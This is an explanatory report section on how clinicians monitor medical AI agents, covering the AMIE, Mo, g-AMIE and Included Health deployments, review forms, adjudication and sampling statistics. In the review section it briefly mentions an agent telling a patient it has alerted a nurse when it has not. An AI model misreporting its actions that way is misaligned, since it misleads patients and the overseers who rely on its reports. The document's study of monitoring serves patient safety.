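The AMIE study ran from April to November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits in that period. AMIE chatted with patients up to five days before an urgent care visit and ended each chat by suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. The physician who supervised the chat was never the clinician who saw the patient at the visit.

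Seven board-certified internists from the hospital supervised the chats, with one assigned to each. After a pilot of ten patients, the team paused recruitment, as planned, while staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to find out whether the supervision worked. They found no reason to change the protocol and continued the study. The review was a good idea because it checked the supervisors as well as the agent, but ten chats can reveal only frequent problems. If supervisors missed something important in 10 percent of chats, the chance of at least one such miss in the pilot would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

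After 50 chats, AMIE became slow because the research system was short of computing power. The team replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of quality. The safety pause had already taken place, so it covered only chats with the first model. Each model handled about 50 of the study's 100 chats.

Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because of the excluded topics. No supervisor stopped a chat under any of the four criteria. Even with no stops in this many chats, the true stop rate could still be about 3 percent.

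The supervisors spoke up three times, during the chat or at its end. In one case the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had referred to the patient's past surgery as upcoming, and the supervisor corrected the date.

The wrong date was harmless. The other two remarks matter more because both concerned emergencies and suggest that AMIE had left something unclear. Under a stricter reading of "potential for clinical harm", a supervisor might have recorded either one as a stop. The count of zero stops therefore depends partly on how strictly these seven physicians interpreted that phrase. If an agent in the example service needed this kind of help at the same rate, monitors would have something to add in about 300 of its 10,000 monthly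 calls.

The study has since passed peer review and appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Press reports on the published version give higher counts. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications among the 98 patients who also attended their appointments, again with no stops. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as chats in which supervisors added missing clinical information. Neither article explains the difference from the earlier three. Perhaps the team changed its definition of a remark, in which case these figures depend heavily on what people choose to record.

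Some problems were invisible to a supervisor during the chat. In 10 of the 98 cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included neither the eventual diagnosis nor anything very close to it, but physicians could establish this only by reviewing the patients' charts eight weeks after the visit. Other physicians later read the transcripts and gave AMIE poor marks for past medical history in two cases, family history in four and medication history in one. Gaps like these don't meet a stop criterion, and they are difficult to spot during a chat because the agent might still ask about the missing history.

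Distress can also surface late. TechTarget reports that one clinician noticed a patient whose anxiety seemed to have risen after AMIE named lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, as a possibility. Distress related to the AI interaction was one of the four criteria for stopping a chat, yet nobody stopped one because of it. The patient may have appeared calm during the chat and worried afterwards, or the worry may have fallen short of "significant". The next clinician could notice such distress, but in 16 of the 60 surveys completed after the visits, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand.

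Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews after the study. They found the start of a session hardest. Patients had to log in with a special username and password and allow screen sharing and microphone access, and some needed a supervisor to talk them through it. Once the chat was running, the supervisors mostly watched, and attention drifts easily in that role. They thought AMIE was thorough and good at steering a rambling patient back to the important details, and compared it to a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. Older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories.

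They also raised hypothetical concerns. AMIE might misjudge an urgent case, feed a patient's health anxiety, or offer too many possible diagnoses in a complex case. Patients or clinicians might rely on it too heavily, and a clinician who had read its suggestions might fix on them too early.

The screen-sharing arrangement also affected who took part, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, not a phone. People over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent care visits in this period, but the study's patients tended to be younger. The supervision therefore excluded some of the patients who would have been hardest for the agent to handle.

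Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The patients knew that a physician was watching, which tends to change how people behave. They may have been less inclined to argue with AMIE or confront it with something they had read online, which can lead a language model into unsafe answers. The team had also screened out pregnancy, mental health complaints and emergencies. No patient in the study went on to emergency care, so AMIE's ability to send a real patient there remains untested. These gaps are serious for anyone who wants to use an agent for triage, but the study is encouraging for taking histories from patients whom staff have already triaged.

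Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, compare live oversight to a senior doctor watching a trainee talk to patients. They describe it as one of several ways to protect patients, along with later review. The comparison only partly holds, because a senior doctor soon stops sitting in on every consultation. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that continuous supervision by physicians takes a lot of resources.

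The same issue will arise at a larger scale in Google's next study. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Once an ethics board had approved it, the trial was to recruit patients across the country and compare the AI with standard practice. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. What the trial can show will depend on how the AI is supervised, which the announcement doesn't specify. If a physician watches every conversation and debriefs every patient, the trial will measure the agent and the physician together.

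### Mo's launch at Alan

Alan introduced Mo to its medical chat service in three stages over four months, ending in October 2024. At first only Alan's employees could use it. Then a small share of members got access, while doctors whom Alan had picked and trained to help develop Mo supervised it. In the last stage Alan offered Mo in half of eligible conversations, and all the service's general practitioners received special training and then supervised it. Each stage lasted until Mo met set milestones for safety and stability. This describes the service as of that autumn, and Alan may have changed its supervision since.

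During the three weeks that Alan studied, 340 patients started a conversation with Mo and 298 completed it. Doctors had 15 minutes to rate each message. They rated 95 percent of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 messages as poor. They hid three messages, which Alan reports caused no harm. The doctors judged no completed conversation dangerous overall, but they flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

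About 5 percent of the completed conversations, or roughly 15, contained an inaccuracy. Since the doctors hid only three messages, the inaccurate message stayed on the patient's screen in most of those conversations, and only the doctor's closing note could correct it. Many of these errors may have been trivial, but the number of hidden messages is a poor measure of the number of errors, just as the number of stops was in Boston.

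Another weakness of the ratings is that the doctor who supervised a conversation at Alan also graded it. A doctor who missed an error while watching is likely to miss it again when grading. In the AMIE study in Boston, some physicians did both jobs, but nobody graded a chat they had supervised. The insurer that built Mo also ran the study of it. Mo's patients were young, with an average age of 33, so they probably had fewer of the long medication lists that slowed down the chats in Boston.

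### How long an error stands

Live supervision protects patients only if the correction arrives before they act on the mistake. The delay is the time the monitor takes to notice the mistake, decide to step in, and reach the patient.

A doctor could meet the 15-minute deadline for reviewing Mo's first message after the patient had already received the last one. In conversations where Alan offered Mo, replies to the patient took a median of 0.2 minutes and patients answered in a median of 1.1 minutes, or about 1.3 minutes per exchange at that pace. Dividing 1,265 messages by 298 completed conversations gives about four messages each, which would take just over five minutes.

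The doctors may usually have been much quicker than the fifteen-minute limit, but *Conversational Medical AI* doesn't report how long they took. Some patients also replied slowly, which gave the doctor more time. Even so, the rule guarantees only a fast correction and can't prevent the patient from reading a bad message.

An early error can also spoil the rest of the conversation. If the agent attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle in its second message, its next questions will be about exercise, and the patient may never mention being short of breath. A doctor who steps in ten minutes later has to go back to the point where the conversation went wrong and take the history again from there, not just withdraw one message.

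Alan could have had a doctor approve every message before patients saw it. A short delay would not have been unusual, since patients who were offered only a doctor waited a median of 4.8 minutes for each reply. But approval would have delayed all 1,265 messages to keep 48 poor or hidden ones from patients, and Mo would have lost much of its speed. Alan's choice seems defensible for everyday questions from young adults, but it would be much harder to defend for an agent that tells people how much insulin to inject.

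Therabot, a chatbot that provides mental health therapy, had a different form of oversight. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff monitored all of its responses and contacted a patient if a response was inappropriate or there was an immediate safety concern. Because the correction comes through a separate contact, it also depends on whether the patient answers the phone or reads the message. Brodeur and colleagues add that the evaluations of both Therabot and Mo reported few safety interventions.

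| Arrangement | How a correction reaches the patient | Delay after the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE, interruption | The supervisor speaks on the open video call | Seconds, if the supervisor notices at once |
| AMIE, debrief | The supervisor talks to the patient after the chat | The rest of the chat |
| Mo, message review | The doctor hides the message and takes over | Up to 15 minutes |
| Mo, closing check-in | The doctor writes to the patient | Until the conversation is over and the doctor has reviewed it |
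| Therabot | Staff contact the patient separately | Until staff have read the response and reached the patient |

How much delay is safe depends on what patients might do before a correction arrives. Wrong advice about a diet that starts next week can go uncorrected for an hour without harm. If the agent wrongly tells a patient holding a tablet to swallow it, a minute is too long. For a patient in a mental health crisis, the words themselves may do harm that a later message cannot undo. Alan kept Mo out of conversations with signs of mental distress, which removed some of the cases where a 15-minute review would have been least adequate. A service that adopts the 15-minute review should also adopt these exclusions.

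Phone calls give the monitor the least time to step in, because the monitor hears a mistake at the same moment as the patient. If the monitor needs ten seconds to recognise it and press the button, an agent speaking at 150 words a minute will say another 25 words. The patient may also hang up first, and the monitor then has to call back and may not get an answer. Listening live to every call in the example service would take more than 1,300 hours a month, not counting debriefs.

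A phone service can reduce the risk by requiring a monitor's approval for the few kinds of statement most likely to do harm. The agent could talk freely about parking, arrival times and the standard preparation while the monitor listens. Before saying anything about changing a medicine, it would tell the patient that it needed to check with a nurse, then wait for the monitor to approve the sentence or take over the call. The patient would have to wait a few seconds, but the monitor would have time to stop a harmful sentence before the patient heard it.

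## Reviewing completed interactions

A nurse reviewing a completed interaction can replay a mumbled sentence, look up a drug, read the chart and ask a colleague before deciding whether the agent made a mistake. A monitor watching live has only seconds to decide. But the review must happen soon enough to help the patient, and the monitor must record the problem precisely enough for the developers to fix it.

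### What the monitor opens

To review a phone call, the monitor needs the recording, the transcript, the patient's chart, the agent's summary of the call, and a log of what the agent did, such as moving an appointment or alerting a nurse. The recording captures any slurred speech or long silences that the transcript leaves out. The transcript is quicker to search, but speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". Without the chart, the monitor may not notice that advice suitable for most patients is wrong for this one. The monitor also needs the log because an agent may tell a patient that it has informed a nurse when it hasn't.

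The monitor should read the agent's summary last and never rely on it alone. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes by three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. About 31 percent of the notes contained at least one verified failure, often in allergy or medication information. Some notes of phone consultations presented the patient's account as findings from a physical examination. A phone agent's summary may be less reliable than a scribe's, because the agent is summarising its own conversation. If it overlooked a symptom during the call, it will probably leave the symptom out of the summary too.

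The agent's conclusion can also sway the monitor. In *SymptomAI* (2026), clinicians read patients' conversations with a symptom-assessment agent and listed possible diagnoses before seeing the agent's. A monitor reviewing phone calls can similarly decide whether a call needed a nurse before checking whether the agent alerted one.

### A model review form

The form should be short enough for a nurse to complete properly at the end of a shift. The monitor can answer "unsure" to any item on the form below, and the call then goes to a second reviewer.

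| Item | Question for the monitor | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Was everything the agent told this patient correct? | Yes, or the wrong words and their time in the recording |
| Omissions | Did the agent fail to ask or say something this call required? | No, or what was missing |
| Missed escalation | Should the agent have handed the case to a human, or done so sooner? | No, or the moment when it should have |
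| Needless escalation | Did the agent hand over something it should have dealt with itself? | No, or what it handed over |
| Severity of harm | If the patient acts on this call, how bad could the result be? | 0 to 3 |
| Likelihood of harm | How likely is that result? | Unlikely, possible or likely |
| Verdict | What should happen now? | Pass, correct the record, or contact the patient |

Review forms need separate items for accuracy and harm because advice can agree with a guideline and still endanger a particular patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where software advised clinicians. The software's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, and 3.4 percent contained hallucinations. The panel still found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent, many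 of which a form with only an accuracy item could have missed.

An agent can also do harm without saying anything false. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 chatbot conversations. In 144 of 270 ratings of how the chatbots confirmed risk, the clinicians saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. They saw a high potential for harm from a failure to flag risk in only four of the 270 ratings of risk detection. The chatbots usually detected the risk but didn't ask the follow-up questions needed to confirm it, which is why the form has an item for omissions.

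Severity and likelihood are separate because a wrong arrival time will probably cause trouble but not much of it, while a wrong insulin dose could kill even if the patient will probably notice it. The clinicians in *SymptomAI* also rated these separately. The severity scale could have four levels:

| Level | Worst plausible result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Inconvenience or confusion, without injury |
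| 2 | Physical or emotional injury that needs extra monitoring or treatment |
| 3 | Hospital admission, lasting injury or death |

The two upper levels draw on the common definition of patient harm given by Duke University (2026), under which a safety event can be an omission or something that could have caused harm but didn't. The monitor should therefore rate what could have happened, even if the patient turns out to be well.

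### Scoring one call

Suppose the agent in the example service phones a 71-year-old woman on Monday about a colonoscopy on Thursday. It confirms her identity and correctly explains when to drink the bowel preparation. In the third minute, she mentions that she felt dizzy on the stairs the day before. The agent says it is sorry to hear that and asks who will drive her home. She says her son will and asks where he can park. The agent sends the question to the nurse line, although its script includes the parking instructions. Before hanging up, it tells her to arrive at 8.30. Its summary records that she understood the preparation and raised no concerns.

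The monitor finds in the chart that the patient takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose water, and that her arrival time is 7.30. The clinic's rules require the agent to refer any report of new dizziness to a nurse.

| Item | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | One error | The arrival time was an hour late |
| Omissions | One | The agent asked nothing about the dizziness |
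| Missed escalation | Yes, in minute three | New dizziness should go to a nurse |
| Needless escalation | Yes | The agent could have answered the parking question |
| Severity of harm | 3 | She could faint, fall and need hospital care |
| Likelihood of harm | Possible | Bowel preparation and a diuretic both remove fluid |
| Verdict | Contact the patient today | She may start the preparation before anyone else speaks to her |

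The agent escalated the wrong issue and failed to escalate the dizziness in the same call, so a single question about whether it "escalated correctly" would have no clear answer. The dizziness counts as both an omission and a missed escalation because the developers could fix one problem without fixing the other. For example, an agent might ask several good questions about dizziness and still not alert a nurse. The call would have passed if the monitor had read only the summary.

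### Contacting the patient and fixing the agent

The nurse should phone the patient that day, ask about the dizziness, correct the arrival time and, if necessary, ask a physician what to do about the diuretic. The call shouldn't wait for a second opinion on whether the agent was at fault. The nurse should also record what the patient has already done. If the patient doesn't answer, the nurse needs a rule about when to try again and whom to tell.

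The developers then need the completed form, the recording, the log and the version of the agent. A reviewer who reports only "unsafe call" gives them little useful information. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) offers a more useful format, modelled on the meetings in which hospital staff discuss deaths and complications. Clinicians fill in set fields about what happened, classify the failure in four parts and assign corrective actions. One of its five example cases concerns a refill of an oestrogen-containing contraceptive for a patient who once had an unexplained blood clot in a deep vein. The proposed remedies are to require a check for past clots before such refills, recommend oestrogen-free alternatives, and flag high-risk refills for a clinician.

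A hospital can hold this kind of review without access to the AI system's logs. It can describe the failure and add a safeguard, but it may have to guess at the cause.

Some remedies don't involve changing the software. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest that a health system might respond to a review of an agent's conversations by revising the escalation rules, narrowing what the agent may discuss, adding human oversight or improving follow-up. In the invented case, the clinic could have a nurse check every call that mentions dizziness until the developers have corrected the agent and tested it on new calls.

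### Included Health's daily review

Few organisations have published what they found by reviewing an agent's real conversations. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* notes that systematic reviews consistently identify the lack of assessment after deployment as a critical gap. Included Health, the American provider that Google chose for its randomised trial, has published such findings. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, answers patients' routine health questions by chat and passes riskier ones to staff.

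Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* summarises the programme, which the company's clinicians and colleagues described in *NEJM Catalyst* in July 2026. Before launch, the team worked through the ways the assistant could fail and tried to provoke it into unsafe answers. The team also used 200 earlier patient chats to train a classifier that labels questions as standard, high-risk or emergency. The pilot ran between June and August 2025 with half the company's patients. Every day for seven weeks, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist reviewed all the assistant's clinical interactions.

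The summary gives percentages without case counts, and the percentages have different denominators.

| Result | Percentage of what | What the figure leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% clinically accurate | Reviewed chat responses | How many conversations contained an inaccurate response |
| 80% appropriately classified and routed | Patient queries | How many of the others needed more urgent help than they got |
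| Guardrail not triggered in 1.7% | High-risk cases, or possibly all queries | How many high-risk cases the classifier missed |
| 65% fewer sent straight to staff | Standard-risk queries that would otherwise have gone to staff | How much staff time this saved |

The number of high-risk queries the guardrail missed depends heavily on whether the 1.7 percent is a share of high-risk queries or of all queries. If patients sent 1,000 queries and 100 were high-risk, the guardrail would have missed about two on the first reading and 17, or about one in six high-risk queries, on the second. The company's wording, "1.7% of high-risk cases", suggests the first reading but doesn't rule out the second.

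The accuracy figure also applies to single responses, not whole conversations. If errors were independent, about 15 percent of four-response chats would contain at least one error. Many of these errors may be trivial, so a severity rating would make the percentage more informative.

One query in five went to the wrong place. Some patients with simple questions may have gone to staff, which wastes time, while others may have needed staff and not reached them. The company reports that the assistant still gave accurate guidance and directed patients to appropriate care when the guardrail failed, and that no response resulted in a diagnosis or an unaddressed safety risk. These findings are reassuring, but they rest on the judgement of the company's own reviewers.

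Reviewing every chat was a strength of the programme because the results couldn't depend on which ones the reviewers chose. But daily review is much slower than Alan's 15-minute limit for messages from Mo, and a patient could act on bad advice hours before anyone read it. Included Health (2026) announced that patients' experience was on a par with the comparison group's. The company recommends continuous human review but doesn't say how much review it continued after the seven weeks.

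### Approving the plan after the conversation

Included Health's patients could read an answer before a clinician had reviewed it. Vedadi and colleagues avoided this with g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), the version of Google's agent that takes the patient's history and leaves all individualised advice for a physician to approve afterwards.

g-AMIE first takes a general history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow the list down. Finally, it summarises what it has heard and asks the patient to correct it or add to it. In one published case, an actor playing a woman with stomach pain waited until this last step to mention that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding. The program that checks g-AMIE's replies for individualised advice can rewrite each one up to three times before the patient sees it.

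The agent writes its case note in SOAP format, with sections for the patient's account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The physician opens a review screen called the clinician cockpit, which ten outpatient physicians helped to design. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message to the patient on the right. The physician uses controls below the message to either approve it or request a follow-up consultation.

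Patient actors played 60 scenarios by text chat. Each actor played the same scenario three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. There were 20 clinicians in each of the two human groups. Like g-AMIE, they had to withhold advice, write a note and draft a message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, oversaw the cases, and 19 others rated the results. Neither the overseers nor the raters were told who had taken the history, but g-AMIE's notes were so much longer that some may have guessed.

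| Share of scenarios, except where stated | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Average share of "red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overseer's edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

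The first row relies on one rater per case. Three medical students who had earlier labelled 1,309 turns of AMIE's dialogue for individualised advice agreed on only 80 percent of them. Still, raters judged that g-AMIE had definitely given such advice in none of the scenarios, compared with 15 percent for the early-career physicians and 5 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

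The high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because independent raters considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43 percent, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and worsened them in 13.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of this, since an unusually good draft has more room to get worse. The overseers and raters may also have imagined different clinics when judging what the patient needed. Some useful edits, such as warnings about when to seek emergency care, may not have affected the diagnostic ratings. According to a qualitative analysis, the overseers did consistently correct invented or misremembered details. The study therefore gives some evidence that physicians catch factual mistakes, but little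 evidence that they improve the agent's diagnoses.

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But in four of the 60 scenarios, the overseer wanted a follow-up consultation. If each of those took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third (1 − 0.60 − 4/60). Overseeing g-AMIE also took slightly longer than overseeing the human groups. Stutz and Harris (2025) attribute this to g-AMIE's wordier notes (*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*).

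The time saving probably comes from the physician not having to conduct the interview. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI drafted reports but did not conduct interviews. The three physicians changed only 8.3 percent of the content on average across 24 cases, but reviewing the drafts took about as long as writing the reports by hand. A physician responsible for a document has to check all of it, including the parts that are correct.

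After the g-AMIE study, seven overseers filled in a workload questionnaire and gave interviews. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They wanted bullet points in place of g-AMIE's long paragraphs. They also wanted to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance, none of which the screen allowed. In a busy clinic, a physician with this workload might be tempted to approve a fluent draft without checking it.

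Using patient actors limits what the study can show. The actors worked from scripts with known answers, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine, hide heavy drinking or describe a symptom that fits no diagnosis. No actor had to wait anxiously for the physician's message or decide whether to follow it. Text chat also left out the patient's voice and appearance. The overseers were experienced in supervising clinical staff but received no specific training for this task. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, warn that the results shouldn't be read as a comparison of AI with clinicians in ordinary practice.

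### When the monitor may be wrong

The disagreements between overseers and raters show a problem for every kind of review, because an objection to what the agent did does not prove that the agent made an error. The clearest example is sepsis reporting. American hospitals report how well they treat severe sepsis, and staff work through a 63-step procedure to decide whether each patient's care passed, failed or fell outside the measure. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's answers with 100 that UC San Diego Health had already reported to the government.

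The model and the staff agreed in 90 cases. A physician who chaired the hospital's sepsis committee examined the other ten and agreed with the model in four. In one of these, the human abstractor had missed a blood-clotting result that indicated organ failure. In two others, the disagreement concerned when the infection was first documented. At this hospital, nurses and then a physician normally check each abstraction before it is reported, so the mistakes had apparently gone unnoticed through several reviews.

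The model was wrong in the other six cases. For instance, it confused palliative radiation therapy with a decision to give comfort care only. Three of the six errors occurred because the system lacked data fields, such as blood pressure readings from an arterial line, and the team added them after the physician's review identified the gaps.

Poursoltan and colleagues, who include Boussina, summarise this study as showing human error in "nearly half" of the discrepancies. With only ten discrepancies, the true share could be between about 12 and 74 percent. The task also followed a detailed rulebook, unlike a patient call. The study shows that human reviewers can be wrong quite often, but its percentage shouldn't be applied to other services.

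AI systems that look for errors can raise even more false alarms. In *One note in three*, automated searches produced 5,898 suspected errors that seemed important enough to pursue. Two AI models then tried to refute each one and rejected all but 618. The models had instructions to reject every suspicion they defensibly could, so they may also have rejected some real errors.

A service can settle disagreements about calls as follows:

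1. A second reviewer with the same kind of training scores the call without seeing the first reviewer's form.
2. If the two differ on an item that affects the verdict, a senior clinician decides. This adjudicator sees both arguments, the recording, the chart and the relevant rule, but not the reviewers' names.
3. The adjudicator records whether the agent was wrong, the reviewer was wrong, both answers were acceptable, or the rule was unclear.
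4. Developers receive the confirmed agent errors, the reviewer gets feedback on any mistake, and the clinic rewrites unclear rules.
5. The service also sends some calls that the first reviewer passed to a second reviewer.

Hippocratic AI used a version of this before deployment. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, complex cases went from its nurses to emergency and primary care physicians for a final decision. The categories in step 3 also have a precedent in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which sorted 115 disagreements between an agent and a human reference answer into six categories, including errors in the human answer, acceptable or ambiguous answers, and clinically insignificant errors. One reviewer sorted them first, and another re-sorted a sample covering all severity levels without seeing the first reviewer's results.

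Without the fifth step, adjudication can only lower the agent's error count, because reviewers clear some flagged calls and never check the rest for errors. To guard against this, Boussina and colleagues had their physician check a random tenth of the 90 cases in which the model and the staff agreed, and the physician found no mistakes. But that was only nine cases, so roughly a quarter of the agreed answers could still have been wrong.

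Second reviews also show how consistently the reviewers apply the form. In *SymptomAI*, three clinicians worked in rotating pairs, and each pair reviewed a third of the conversations. This arrangement lets a service check whether one reviewer is unusually strict without having all three score every call.

Percent agreement can be misleading when most calls pass. If two reviewers each failed a random 5 percent of calls without listening to them, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so these two reviewers would score about 0. In the sepsis study, the model and the staff agreed 90 percent of the time. They would have agreed about 45 percent of the time by chance, given how often each chose each category. Kappa was therefore (0.90 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.82.

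An AI model could provide a cheaper second opinion. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested one on 1,285 interactions between patients and an assistant that answers questions about procedures at two Mayo Clinic sites. The judge's four-category ratings matched those of the physician reviewers for 93.1 percent of the interactions, but it accepted about one in ten responses that the physicians had classed as incorrect. A service could use such a judge to find calls to review again, but a clinician should still decide the disputed ones.

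## Choosing which interactions to review

Reviewing every call, as Included Health did with its chats, would take the example service more than 1,300 hours a month, so its monitors will probably have to review a sample. If they pick the calls most likely to contain errors, they will find more errors but get a false idea of how common errors are. A random sample gives a fair estimate, but they will spend most of their time on calls where nothing went wrong.

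### Ways to draw a sample

In a simple random sample, every call has the same chance of selection. Software should draw the calls from the complete log, including those that failed or ended early, and monitors shouldn't swap a long or unpleasant call for an easier one. The share of sampled calls with errors is then a fair estimate of the share across the whole service. A random sample can also reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. But it finds rare errors slowly. If one call in 200 contains an error, a monitor will listen for an average of 27 hours to find one.

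For a stratified sample, the service divides the calls into groups and draws at random from each, at rates that can differ. This helps with small groups of patients. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 monthly calls are in Spanish. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 40 of them, whereas a stratified sample could include 300.

Stratifying by risk finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 calls involve changing a medicine, and 2 percent of these contain an error, compared with 0.1 percent of the rest. Monitors who review 500 calls at random will find one or two errors on average. If they draw 300 of the 500 from the medicine calls, they will find about six.

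The service needs evidence about where its agent tends to fail. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 32,000 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's answer, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain because one language model played the teenagers and another scored the conversations. Still, it may be worth creating a separate sampling group for calls in which a patient argues with the agent.

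Results from the cases already reviewed can also guide which cases to review next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this on software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The software's accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories, and the auditing program learned to draw more cases from the weak ones. "Anytime-valid" means that the auditor can check the evidence after every case and stop early without increasing the risk of a false alarm. A service that samples this way should still review some calls from the strong categories, because an update could reduce accuracy there.

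Triggered review selects interactions where the agent escalated, the patient complained or hung up, or a nurse reported a problem. It is the quickest way to find problems that somebody has already noticed. But patients can't complain about a wrong dose they believe is right, so complaints reveal rudeness more reliably than clinical errors.

Most services will need a mix of all flagged calls, extra calls from risky or small groups, and a random draw from everything else.

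### Why part of the sample must be random

Reviewing only flagged calls shows how often the flags are right, but not how many errors they miss, because those errors are in calls nobody has reviewed.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes, a public chatbot in Germany that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. A separate language model rated each conversation and flagged 212 for human review, and negative user feedback added 12 more. After a first reading, 45 of these went to neurologists, who confirmed five critical events.

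The neurologists also reviewed a random 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the model had rated "good" and found critical errors in four. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of critical errors is 1.6 to 9.8 percent, so about 29 to 177 of the 1,803 conversations could contain one.

The random sample also revealed different problems with jAImes. Three of the five events in the first group involved suicidal users, and only one was a factual error. All four events in the random sample were factual errors about drugs. In one, jAImes inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease. In another, it identified a levodopa preparation as selegiline, a different drug. Talk of suicide is easy to flag, but a factual error in a fluent answer is hard to distinguish from a correct statement. A team that saw only the flagged cases would probably have concentrated on the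 crisis protocol and left the drug errors uncorrected.

Lange and colleagues used a simple random sample of conversations because they had no earlier evidence about which ones were riskier. They chose the sample size based on how much time the two neurologists had. Each neurologist read a different half, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. The chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that commissioned it are co-authors, but neither helped decide which events were critical.

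*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking research done by AI systems, similarly combines random and risk-based selection. It recommends choosing some audits at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it, to track trends. It adds that when failures are rare, auditors need risk cues to find them early.

### How many calls to review

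Suppose a share *p* of calls contains a certain error. The chance that one randomly chosen call is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* such calls all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs in one call out of 500, a random sample of 1,000 calls has about an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one call with the error. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 1,500 reviews, or 200 hours in the example service.

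| How common the error is | Chance of seeing it in 100 reviews | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 reviews | Reviews for a 95 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 calls | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 500 calls | 18% | 86% | About 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 calls | 10% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 calls | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |

The last row amounts to reviewing every call for three months. Random sampling is a poor way to find such rare errors, even potentially fatal ones.

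The 3/n bound on the error rate after a clean review comes from the same formula. It is the error rate p at which a clean review would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

For AMIE's 100 chats without a stop, the bound is 3 percent. Doctors judged none of Mo's 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, which gives a bound of about 1 percent. In a service with 10,000 calls a month, those bounds correspond to 300 stopped calls and about 100 dangerous ones.

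The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If monitors review 500 calls at random and find no errors, the bound for the whole service is 0.6 percent. If only 40 of those calls are in Spanish, the bound for Spanish calls is 7.5 percent. Reviewing 300 Spanish calls without finding an error would lower that bound to 1 percent.

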